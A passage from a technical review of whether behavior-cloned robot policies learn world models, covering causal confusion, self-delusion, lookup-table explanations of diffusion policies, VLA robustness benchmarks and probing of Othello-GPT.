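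A policy may gain little from this anticipation when it executes the whole chunk, because its choice of "lift" or "regrasp" does not depend on whether this particular push slips. The second action suits the situation with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, whereas the demonstrator's always did. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) gives a general measure of the gap between the recorded outcomes and the outcomes when a robot replays the same actions without looking. The robot can avoid the problem by carrying out only the push and then looking again, but then the second half of the chunk goes unused.

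Chunked policies often work better than one-step policies, but there are possible explanations that don't require the policy to foresee what its actions will do. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) found an advantage even with a continuous stream of new training data, so overfitting could not explain it. The paper considers two other explanations. One-step policies sample actions more often, which lets errors build up faster, and they may miss dependencies between a demonstrator's successive actions that the current state doesn't reveal. Removing these dependencies from the data narrowed the gap, which supports the second explanation. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) similarly finds that longer chunks preserve a demonstrator's strategy when the environment is nearly deterministic, while observing the environment more often works better when it is very random.

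### Taking an effect for a cause

Cloned policies sometimes seem to mistake an effect of an action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A policy learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking usually lasts more than a moment, the light predicts the driver's next action well, and the policy can achieve a low training loss by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, such a policy won't start braking for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes. The policy drives better if the developer covers the dashboard, even though it then has less information.

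De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the policy with this extra input was better at predicting the expert's actions in recordings it had not seen, but scored fewer points when it played. They point to a similar pattern in Wang and colleagues' earlier experiments on simulated driving. Policies that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than those that didn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and covered about half the distance.

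A forward model would predict that braking turns on the light. Yet causal confusion doesn't prove that a policy lacks such a model. A network could predict the light perfectly and still use it as a signal to brake, because using any input that helps predict the demonstrator's next action lowers the training loss. The failure does show that a policy can have a low loss, even on new recordings, while getting cause and effect backwards.

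The remedy proposed by de Haan and colleagues requires more than recorded demonstrations. They trained a single network to act with any chosen subset of its inputs, then searched for the right subset by letting the policy act and measuring its reward, or by asking the expert what to do in states where policies using different subsets disagreed. Other methods rely on prior knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading input is the previous action, and needs no access to the environment during training. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a criterion for choosing which inputs a cloned policy may safely use, but someone must first supply a diagram of what causes what. In a simulated test, a policy that followed the criterion matched the expert.

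The problem depends heavily on the type of policy. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small network could predict each action from the one before. Policies that output a single best action were more predictable than the expert, as one would expect of policies that copy their own past actions. Diffusion policies, which generate actions from noise much as flow-matching policies do, had the opposite fault, with successive actions roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's. Torne and colleagues improved these policies by also training them to reconstruct their past actions from past observations. This task resembles learning an inverse model, but the observations included the positions of the robot's own joints, so the policy could succeed without learning anything about the objects it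 moved.

*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) questions whether long histories are as harmful as earlier work suggested. With a suitable architecture and enough demonstrations, diffusion policies handled many past observations well. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the center of a table, move its arm away, and then push the block back to where it started. Policies with long histories failed when the researchers halved the usual amount of data, but mainly because they pushed badly. When they completed both pushes, they usually remembered where the block belonged. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, and note that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

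*CofactVLA* (2026) applies the term to VLAs that follow the scene and neglect the instruction, like those that carried out familiar tasks when given an empty prompt. Its method compares the actions a VLA would take with and without the instruction. This isolates the effect of language on the action but doesn't address how the action affects the world.

### Taking one's own action for evidence

A policy that receives its own past actions can also mispredict their results. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A network trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, learns that each box is opened half the time and that a prize always follows. If it then acts by imitation, it picks a box at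 random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

The prediction is accurate for the expert, whose choice of box was evidence about the prize, but the network's own choice provides no such evidence. In Yu's notation, the network has learned P(y | h, a), but predicting the effects of its own actions requires P(y | h, do(a)). Exchangeability fails because the expert knew something that the recordings omit. Ortega and colleagues use the term *self-delusion* for the error of treating one's own actions as evidence in this way. So a probe could find a detailed prediction of what follows each action in a policy's activations, and that prediction could still be wrong about the policy's own actions.

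Self-delusion can also keep a policy from learning by trial and error. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. If an imitator starts with no idea which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the imitator treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. In two of three runs, such an imitator settled on a wrong arm. When Ortega and colleagues changed the calculation to treat past pulls as interventions, the imitator was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

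The correction is simple given a complete model of the expert and the machine, but learning it from data is harder. Ortega and colleagues train the network by letting it choose its own action and then having the expert reveal what they would have done at that point. Recordings don't allow this, because once the network chooses differently from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the network's choice may come from a machine with a different best arm. This remains true even if the data include every possible sequence. Ortega and colleagues leave open how to solve the problem with demonstrations alone, but expect the problem to be negligible where observations reveal what the expert knew. This may often be the case for a robot whose cameras show the block, the target and the obstacles.

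*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes both failures to a hidden common cause. In the driving example, a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. If the policy can't detect the hazard well, it relies on the light instead. Ortega and colleagues, however, distinguish self-delusion from confounded observations, because self-delusion arises only once the network's own actions enter its history.

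Later work has mostly tried to fix this by letting the policy act. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) compares learners that practice in the environment with learners that use only recordings. Given access to the history, learners that practice can handle hidden information, while those that use only recordings may rely too heavily on their own past actions, depending on the problem.

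Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, identified a related failure, in which a policy acts as though someone less competent will choose its later actions. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A network that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. These odds reflect how often the random players won, although the network itself would play the remaining diamonds correctly and always win. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the network on its own actions reduces this failure and removes self-delusions. This retraining is no longer behavior cloning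 from a fixed set of recordings, because it adds the interventions that demonstrations lack.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Despite these failures, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a passive learner can still find out what its actions do, at least when the demonstrator performs experiments. Their simplest task has five variables, A to E, some of which affect others through links that change in every episode. An expert first sets each variable in turn and observes what happens to the rest. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best variable to change. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network with memory to copy the expert's actions by plain behavior cloning.

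In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test it had the strongest influence on E. The cloned policy carried out its experiments, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. The optimal strategy matched the policy's choices better than did rules based on correlations between the variables, or simpler rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. In another version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The policy learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations that had never occurred in training.

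This is the clearest case so far of a cloned policy using information about the effects of its actions. The link from D to E did not exist in the training data, so training could not have stored it in the network's weights. The policy must have kept the results of its experiments in memory and based its choice on them. It may have needed little prediction beyond that, since it could remember what changing D had done a few steps earlier and repeat the change. But behavior cloning had at least taught it to find out what an action does and act accordingly.

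Lampinen and colleagues present the result as a qualification of Pearl's argument that systems trained only to fit data cannot reason about interventions. They argue that passive data need not be purely observational, just as the results of an experiment do not become observational when someone reads about them. The policy also escapes the limits in Yu's theorem because it can try things out while it is running. It still could not tell the ordinary table from the one with the ratchet by studying demonstrations, but it might find out by pushing left if given the chance.

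Language helped in more complicated versions. In one, an agent had to discover whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It learned this much more readily when it also had to predict explanations of what each experiment had shown. A 70-billion-parameter language model, trained only to predict text, could apply the strategy when the relevant feature had never been relevant in its four examples, but only if those examples included explanations or reasoning. VLAs start from networks with similar training and might inherit some of this ability, though Lampinen and colleagues did not test robots.

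Results on other sequence models are mixed. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), transformers learned the preconditions and effects of actions from random sequences of actions, well enough for a planner to use them. The sequences were labeled to show which actions were possible, and their randomness supplied the variety that Ghosh found important. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) shows that transformers trained on next-token prediction do not learn to rely only on the causally relevant parts of their context. Changing the training method fixes this, but larger models and more data do not.

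Whether ordinary robot demonstrations can teach anything similar depends on whether the demonstrators experiment. The expert in the five-variable task had to, because it began every episode without the information it needed. A person steering a robot arm already knows what pushing does, and developers generally want demonstrations without fumbling. A demonstrator could provide a suitable example by nudging an unfamiliar block to judge its weight before pushing it properly, but the policy would need enough memory to connect the nudge with the push. Many cloned policies receive only the current image and perhaps one or two before it, so they could copy the nudge but not use what it revealed.

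## Experiments testing whether policies are lookup tables

A *lookup-table policy* imitates a demonstrator by finding the stored observation most similar to what the robot sees now and replaying the actions recorded with it. It does this without predicting what the actions will do, so if trained networks work the same way, their success at a task is not evidence that they have a forward model. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that diffusion policies trained on small datasets do work this way and benefit from it.

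Their argument starts from the observation that diffusion policies control robots well despite overfitting, which normally makes a network perform worse in use. Developers typically train a policy on 50 to 200 demonstrations, although the network often has more than 100 million parameters, and they keep training long after its error on held-out recordings has started to rise.

### Thirty recordings of a robot grasping a cup

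He et al. trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup. The cup stood in a different position each time, and the positions were evenly spaced over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the arm's wrist.

To measure copying, they compared each action sequence from the policy with all the training sequences and calculated a similarity score:

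S = 1 − d(new, nearest) / d(nearest, second nearest)

Here d is the average distance between matching points on two sequences. If the new path is 1 centimeter from the nearest recording, and that recording is 10 centimeters from the second-nearest, the score is 0.9. An exact copy scores 1, and a path halfway between two recordings scores 0.5.

With the cup at a training position, the scores were close to 1. This alone is little evidence that the policy is a lookup table, because the recorded motion is the right one for that position. When the cup was between training positions, the policy's path closely matched one of the four nearest recordings. A policy that had learned how the grasp depends on the cup's position should have produced a path between the recordings. The path also closely matched a single recording when the researchers gradually moved the cup through the empty square or out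 of the fixed camera's view.

They also added objects such as a hammer and a roll of tape, changed the shadows, and replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced a sequence very close to one in its training data. When the images were unfamiliar, it tended to produce the same one or two sequences.

The interpolation tests are better evidence than the cat and dog results, which are the most striking part of the study. In the distractor tests, the cup remained at a training position, so replaying the recording for that position was still correct, and the policy did this in five of seven altered scenes. Its mistakes are informative mainly because they were also near copies of recordings, rather than the erratic movement one might have expected. The similarity score measures copying, not success, and He and colleagues do not claim that the replayed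 actions were effective.

### A table built on purpose

If the diffusion policy is effectively a lookup table, an explicit table should perform as well. He et al. built one, the *Action Lookup Table*. Its encoder turns the two camera images, and in some versions the gripper's position, into a short list of numbers. Training the encoder doesn't involve the actions. Instead, it fits pairs of images made by altering the same frame in different ways, such as changing the colors. The encoder learns to give the two versions similar numbers and different frames dissimilar ones.

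The program then encodes every demonstration frame and stores the result with the demonstration's number and the frame's position in it. When the robot runs, the program encodes the current images, finds the most similar stored frame and replays the actions that followed it. If the best match falls below a similarity threshold, the program flags the situation as unfamiliar and the robot carries out a safe fallback. The robot therefore shows a kind of caution without predicting what might go wrong.

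When the cup was in its training positions, the lookup table and the diffusion policy both completed every grasp. The table took about 0.009 seconds to choose its actions and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes for the diffusion policy. A simpler table that compared raw pixels retrieved the right demonstration every time but completed only 63.3% of the grasps.

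The perfect scores support the hypothesis less than they seem to. When the cup is exactly where it was in a recording, any accurate robot should be able to grasp it by repeating the recorded motion. The comparison shows that a lookup table is enough to pass that test, but not that the network contains one. The evidence for that is still the copying between positions.

### How a flow-matching head can memorize

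The training loss of these policies helps to explain why copying is possible. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give the version for flow matching. During training, a program takes a demonstrated chunk a and random noise z and mixes them:

x = τ·a + (1 − τ)·z

The network receives x, the progress variable τ and the observation o. Its target is a − z, the constant velocity that would carry the noise z to the chunk a as τ goes from 0 to 1. Since the loss is squared error, the best output is the average of a − z over all pairs of chunk and noise that could have produced x.

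Solving the mixing formula for z gives z = (x − τ·a) / (1 − τ), and therefore

a − z = (a − x) / (1 − τ)

With a finite set of stored chunks a₁, a₂ and so on, the average becomes a weighted sum:

v(x, τ, o) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (aᵢ − x) / (1 − τ)

wᵢ ∝ k(o, oᵢ) · exp( −‖x − τ·aᵢ‖² / (2(1 − τ)²) )

The weights add up to 1. The exponential is large when adding a likely amount of noise to chunk aᵢ could have produced x. The factor k(o, oᵢ) measures how much the network treats the current observation o as the same as oᵢ, the observation stored with aᵢ. If the network can tell all the training images apart, k is zero for all but one chunk. The velocity then always points at that chunk, and every random start ends at it.

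Suppose the network does confuse two images. In one recording the demonstrator went round an obstacle on the right, which a single number, +1, can represent, and in the other on the left, −1. If k is equal for both, the weight of the rightward chunk is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−2τx / (1 − τ)²))

Starting from a random value of 0.3 and taking ten steps gives:

| τ | Draft x | Weight of +1 |
|---|---|---|
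| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | |

The draft drifts towards the middle while both chunks are plausible. As τ grows, (1 − τ)² shrinks, so a small difference in distance eventually determines the weights, and the draft moves towards +1. By symmetry, a start at −0.3 ends at −1. The last step always moves the draft to the weighted average of the chunks, but by then one weight is almost 1, so that average is practically a stored chunk.

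If k gave the rightward chunk a weight of 0.7 and the other chunk 0.3, 70% of random starts would end at +1 and 30% at −1, with almost none in between, provided the steps were small enough. This fits the results for a cup between training positions, where the policy used one recording instead of blending several. He et al. trained a diffusion policy, but they cite earlier work showing that the diffusion loss also has an exact solution that can only reproduce training examples.

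The formula doesn't prove that a policy must copy a training action when it sees a new image. The training loss has no term for images outside the data, so the policy's behavior there depends on how the network generalizes. At the first of two training images, the best velocity is (a₁ − x) / (1 − τ), and at the second it is (a₂ − x) / (1 − τ). If the network's output changed gradually between the two images, then at the halfway point every start would end at (a₁ + a₂) / 2. A policy that averaged in this way would fit the training data perfectly, and so would one that copied a₁ or a₂. Averaging would produce a sensible reach for a cup halfway between two positions, but it would also steer the robot into the obstacle.

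Network size and the amount of training data affect whether a model memorizes its training data or generalizes. He and colleagues trained small diffusion models to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters, trained on 20 points, reproduced those points and little else. With 100,000 points, it learned the whole outline. A network with 146 parameters turned the star into something like a hexagon even with the larger dataset. When trained on a few points from an ellipse, the large network sometimes filled in the curve where those points lay close together, so it did not only memorize even with little data. He and colleagues expect that robot policies may begin to generalize over actions as datasets grow.

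They also held out a third of the demonstrations in one run. The error on this held-out data was lowest at around step 650, when the policy still reproduced its training actions badly, and they conclude that overfitting is necessary. But Pan and colleagues found that held-out error poorly predicts a policy's success. One of their policies succeeded 6% of the time when it generated its actions in one step and 72% when it used three, while its held-out error hardly changed. A policy may therefore behave better on new positions even as its held-out error rises.

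### Nearest neighbors as a rival to neural networks

Imitation by lookup is older than diffusion policies. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, introduced a method called VINN, which encodes the current image, finds the k most similar images in the demonstrations and averages their actions:

â = Σᵢ exp(−‖e − eᵢ‖) · aᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−‖e − eᵢ‖)

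Here e is the encoding of the current image and eᵢ is the encoding of a stored image. If the two nearest images are at distances 1 and 2, their actions get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Because VINN averages stored actions, it can output actions that no demonstrator took. It also looks up a new action at every step.

With 71 demonstrations of opening kitchen cabinets, a robot using VINN succeeded 80% of the time on doors from the demonstrations and 40% of the time in new scenes. The strongest competing methods reached 53.3% and 3.3%. On larger sets of pushing and stacking recordings, ordinary behavior cloning predicted the demonstrators' actions about as closely as VINN did. Lookup tables like VINN were therefore competitive on small datasets even before the current generation of policies, and how well they generalized depended on which observations the encoder represented as similar.

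Pan and colleagues tested the same lookup method on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. It never succeeded when it looked up one action at a time, and its best success rate was 12%, with chunks of 16 actions. Flow-matching policies averaged 78%, and policies with similar networks that output a single best chunk averaged 58%. Pan and colleagues conclude that lookup may explain success on easy tasks but not on this one.

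This rules out only one lookup table, and its design was rather unfavorable. It averaged five neighbors, which blurs the fine movements that an insertion needs, and it computed similarity from the simulator's measurements instead of using a learned encoder like the one in the Action Lookup Table. Still, the gap between 12% and 78% is large, and anyone who thinks the networks work as lookup tables on Tool-Hang would have to produce a table that succeeds there.

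In a broader study covering 28 benchmarks, Pan and colleagues examined why generative heads help. Policies that output a single best chunk did about as well on most tasks once they used the same kind of network, and fell behind mainly where precision mattered. This counts against the common explanation that generative heads help because they can represent several ways of doing a task. When Pan and colleagues drew many chunks from a flow-matching policy at deliberately ambiguous moments, the chunks formed one cluster. Averaging 64 of them hardly reduced success (from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang), though the average should have been useless if the policy had been choosing at random between very different recordings. The two-chunk example therefore shows something such a head can do but usually does not. Demonstrations are sparse enough that two nearly identical observations rarely come with conflicting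 actions.

A much simpler policy performed as well as flow matching. Its network drafts an action chunk from the observation. The policy then scales the draft by 0.9 and runs the network again to refine it. During training, the second step receives a demonstrated chunk mixed with a little noise, so the network learns to repair imperfect drafts. Removing either the noise or the second step eliminated the advantage.

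Pan and colleagues tested what the refinement does by disturbing the robot and comparing the policy's next action with those recorded in the most similar training states. They measured the part of the action that no weighted combination of the recorded actions could reproduce, and found that it was smaller for the refining policies. Refinement seems to pull actions towards combinations of demonstrated ones, which is less strict than replay but still depends on the recordings. Pan and colleagues can't yet explain why this happens. Their account, in which the extra computation corrects commands, supports the idea of a forward model no more than the lookup hypothesis does.

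### Large policies on altered tasks

VLAs learn from far more than 30 demonstrations, but the final stage of their training is often narrow. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) created the altered version of LIBERO on which OpenVLA and π0 failed whenever objects were moved. They point out that LIBERO's own tests repeat the training tasks with invisibly small changes in object position, so a policy can score over 90% by recall.

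Some of the failures they describe look very much like replay. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm went to its usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. Replacing the instruction with random letters left the motion almost unchanged. A policy could put a bowl on a stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks, but failed when the instruction asked for both in sequence. π0.5 was somewhat more robust than the others. It still sometimes succeeded when the target object was moved by up to about 0.4 units in the simulator, while OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero success beyond 0.2.

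In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs while changing seven aspects of the tasks one at a time. Changing the camera's viewpoint cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the arm's starting pose cut it to 6.6%. Adding irrelevant objects lowered the success rates of π0 and several others only slightly, but moving the target object lowered them considerably more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the targets usually are.

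They also blacked out the cameras. With no images, success fell to nearly zero. With only the fixed camera blacked out, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of trials. The policies therefore depended on what the cameras showed during the task, rather than blindly replaying a single memorized movement. A lookup table would also depend on the images if the program consulted it repeatedly.

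More varied training helped. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations with an automated pipeline for varying the tasks and used them to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT further:

| What changed in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Instruction wording | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
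| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All tests | 67.9% | 79.5% |

These gains do not show that the policy stopped retrieving, since a table with recordings from more viewpoints would also cope better with a new one. The arm's starting pose is the most interesting row. A policy that knew how its commands move the arm could work its way back from an unfamiliar pose, and this policy usually could not. (A reactive rule that steered the gripper towards the object would help too, so success here would not have proved that it had a forward model.)

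Newer policies do better on altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO trials and, with no extra training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus result matches what Fei and colleagues achieved with 20,000 additional demonstrations. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a score of 85.7% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. The best of the rival policies in that comparison, some of which also learn to predict, succeeded in 89.7% of tasks that changed the arm's starting pose. Large rearrangements of the scene and new viewpoints remained difficult.

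The strict form of He and colleagues' finding therefore does not carry over to large policies. Near-exact copying of whole action sequences is well supported for one small dataset with a single task. Several large VLAs behaved similarly on LIBERO in 2025, but these benchmarks measure success rather than closeness to a stored sequence, so a policy could also fail them by learning a poor rule. Policies that succeed on 80% or more of such altered tasks must at least judge similarity in a way that ignores much of what changed. The comparison with a lookup table explains less as a policy's encoder and blending contribute more in this way.

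### What replay can do with feedback

Replaying demonstrated actions requires no knowledge of dynamics, but it can still correct mistakes if the robot checks the scene often enough. Suppose a demonstrator moves a block 8 centimeters to its target with pushes of 4, 2, 1 and 1 centimeters. A robot repeats the sequence, but its second push slips and leaves the block 4 centimeters from the target. If the robot replays the remaining pushes without looking, the block stops 2 centimeters short. If it consults the lookup table before every push, it finds the frame in which the block was 4 centimeters away, repeats the 2-centimeter push, and reaches the target with the last two pushes.

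The robot tried again without expecting a result or detecting the slip, though an observer might say it had noticed. This follows Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model, with recordings in place of hand-written rules. According to He et al., diffusion policies succeed for a similar reason: they replay memorized sequences but keep choosing new ones as new images arrive. Competent recovery from small errors is therefore weak evidence that a policy predicts the results of its actions.

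The method works only if the block slips into a position that the recordings cover. If the block turns sideways and no demonstration shows this, the push recorded with the nearest frame may be the wrong one. How well lookup works depends on how many situations the table has to cover.

### How large the table must be

In 1989, some researchers proposed that robots should look up their current situation in a table instead of planning. The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that the table would be impossibly large. He defined a *universal plan* as a function that assigns an action to every possible situation. A robot with n on-off sensors can meet 2ⁿ situations, so even a camera with only 100 black-and-white pixels would require a table with about 10³⁰ entries.

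Ginsberg's argument also covers compressed tables. Suppose that an electronic circuit has to represent the plan, and that the plan makes a single yes-or-no decision in each situation. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such plans, but a circuit with g gates can take at most

16^g · (g + n)^(2g+1)

different forms, because each gate is one of 16 types and each of the 2g + 1 connections comes from one of g + n places. There must be at least as many circuits as plans. With 20 sensors, this requires about 31,000 gates, and with 30 sensors about 20 million, so a typical plan needs a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

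Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The plan has to cover every possible arrangement of the blocks, and there are more than 9! (362,880) of them. He also imagined a baby who keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second. A person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in another room, but a table written in advance would include these solutions only if whoever wrote it had thought of them. Ginsberg accepted that approximate tables might be good enough for activities such as walking, but for anything that benefits from thought, he wanted the robot to observe and think before acting.

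David Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that by the same counting argument vision would be impossible, since the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. The argument applies to a function picked at random, but useful functions have structure that a small circuit can exploit. A robot can also keep a little information from one moment to the next, which a function of the current sensor readings cannot.

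Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks. Using a control circuit of 152 gates, it solved a problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. The circuit directs a few visual markers. It moves one marker down a stack to the table, reads the letter on the bottom block, places a second marker on another block with that letter, and removes anything on top of it. Then it puts the block in place and moves the first marker up one block. Blockhead has no model of the world, and Chapman thought a model would have been a hindrance, because most of what it would represent is irrelevant to the next move.

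The figure of 152 gates understates the size of the design because it leaves out the visual system, which read the positions and letters directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had made a similar complaint about an earlier solution, whose author supplied sensors that already reported which block to move. Chapman also knew what moving a block does when he designed the circuit. But his reply to the general argument is still correct. A policy that covers a huge number of situations can't list them all, so it must exploit some regularity, and that regularity need not be a forward model. For example, the rule "push from the side facing away from the target" covers every position on the table without predicting what the push will do.

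The exchange limits what we can conclude when a cloned policy generalizes well. A VLA that succeeds in thousands of arrangements it has never seen is not a plain list of recordings. It might have learned how objects respond to pushes, or it might have learned a compact rule of Blockhead's kind, and the size of the problem doesn't favor either explanation. Tasks like the one with the baby, where a good solution depends on an unusual consequence that no standing rule covers, would distinguish these possibilities better.

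### Tables that contain a recoverable model

A lookup table can also satisfy the theorem that general agents contain world models, since the theorem concerns only an agent's choices. For the bets on ten pushes, a table with one entry per threshold would list "lift" seven times and then "push" four times. These entries record the probability of 0.7 as definitely as writing the number would.

A table of 100 squares with four commands has 40,000 combinations of square, command and next square, so the opening actions for all these bets would fill 440,000 entries. The policy would need more entries to carry out the bets, mostly to bring the block back after each try. The total is large but finite, and the resulting policy would be a lookup table and also have a recoverable model. Somebody who knew the probabilities, or had watched an expert place the bets, would still have to fill in the entries.

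The Action Lookup Table falls far short of the theorem's conditions, because it accepts no goals and holds recordings of only one task. Its memory does contain a kind of prediction, however. It stores every frame with its place in a demonstration, so a researcher could find the frame that matches the current image and read off the encoding of the next one. That encoding would often be a good forecast of what the robot is about to see. It would be a closed-loop prediction, since it covers only the action that the demonstrator took. Deleting the forecast and keeping the commands would not change the actions the policy chooses.

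## Evidence from networks trained on games and mazes

In a board game or a simulated maze, researchers know exactly what every action does, so they can compare what a network encodes with the truth. They can also edit the network's activations and work out in advance how its moves should change. The best-studied networks of this kind had different training signals, and only some of them received the current state:

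| Network | Task | Training signal | Receives the current state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Continue a board game | Recorded moves | No |
| TaxiGPT | Continue a taxi route | Recorded turns | No |
| Blind navigation agents | Reach a point in an unfamiliar house | Reward | Only their own position and heading |
| DRC | Push boxes onto targets (Sokoban) | Reward | Yes |
| Leela's policy network | Choose a chess move | Moves favored by a search program | Yes |

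### A board that the network never sees

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue records of the board game Othello. Each record lists, in order, the squares where the two players placed their discs. The network never receives the board, the rules or any indication that the squares form a grid.

Whether a move is legal depends on the discs' colors, which the list doesn't give. A player has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one already on the board, and the trapped discs then change color. Suppose a row contains only a black disc on C and a white one on D, and Black plays on E. The disc on D turns black, which leaves no white disc at the far end of the line, so White can't use this row to play on F. If D had stayed white, White could play on F. So to predict legal moves, the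 network has to infer how earlier moves changed the colors.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because a second version, trained without the games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary games. A nonlinear probe misread the contents of a square 1.7% of the time on the trained network, compared with 26.2% on an untrained one.

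Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. If the network used this encoding, its predictions should have matched the legal moves on the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 compared with 2.59). Such boards never appeared in training, so the network could not have memorized the legal moves for them.

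Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding than had first appeared, in which the network labels discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe for these labels was up to 99.6% accurate, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's encoding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models learned to represent the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) covers several versions of the rules and found that a probe fitted to the classic game worked about as well for editing the network's encoding of a variant's board.

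Richens and colleagues distinguish a representation of the current state, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board, from a model that predicts the next state. Othello-GPT still partly resembles such a model because it takes moves as input. A researcher can replace the latest move with another legal one and decode the board that would have resulted. Nanda and colleagues could also decode which discs the latest move had flipped. When they removed this signal for one disc, the network mostly predicted moves as though the disc had not flipped. The network therefore computes the effects of moves and uses them, but only after a move appears in its input. Its task never requires it to predict the result of a move it might make.

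Training on championship games is formally behavior cloning with past actions as the only observations. The resulting network predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of board squares. These errors might occur because experts make less varied moves than a random player, but the championship set was also more than 100 times smaller than the set of random games.

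Even the network trained on random games seems to take shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, a simpler rule about empty squares and their neighbors may be enough to identify legal moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, accept that such a network may have a world model that only partly explains its behavior.

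In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained sequence models further on a few labeled games. A model that organized its knowledge by board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board, and treat different boards independently. The models instead tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. Training by imitation does little to make a network distinguish states that require the same output. The paper also reports that a network that predicted planetary orbits well implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the data used to train it further.

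### From one intersection to the next

TaxiGPT predicts a taxi's next turn from its starting point, its destination and the turns so far. Vafa et al. (2024) reconstructed a map of Manhattan from the routes it generated and found streets that don't exist, which suggested that the network had no coherent model of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's activations and found a largely correct map.

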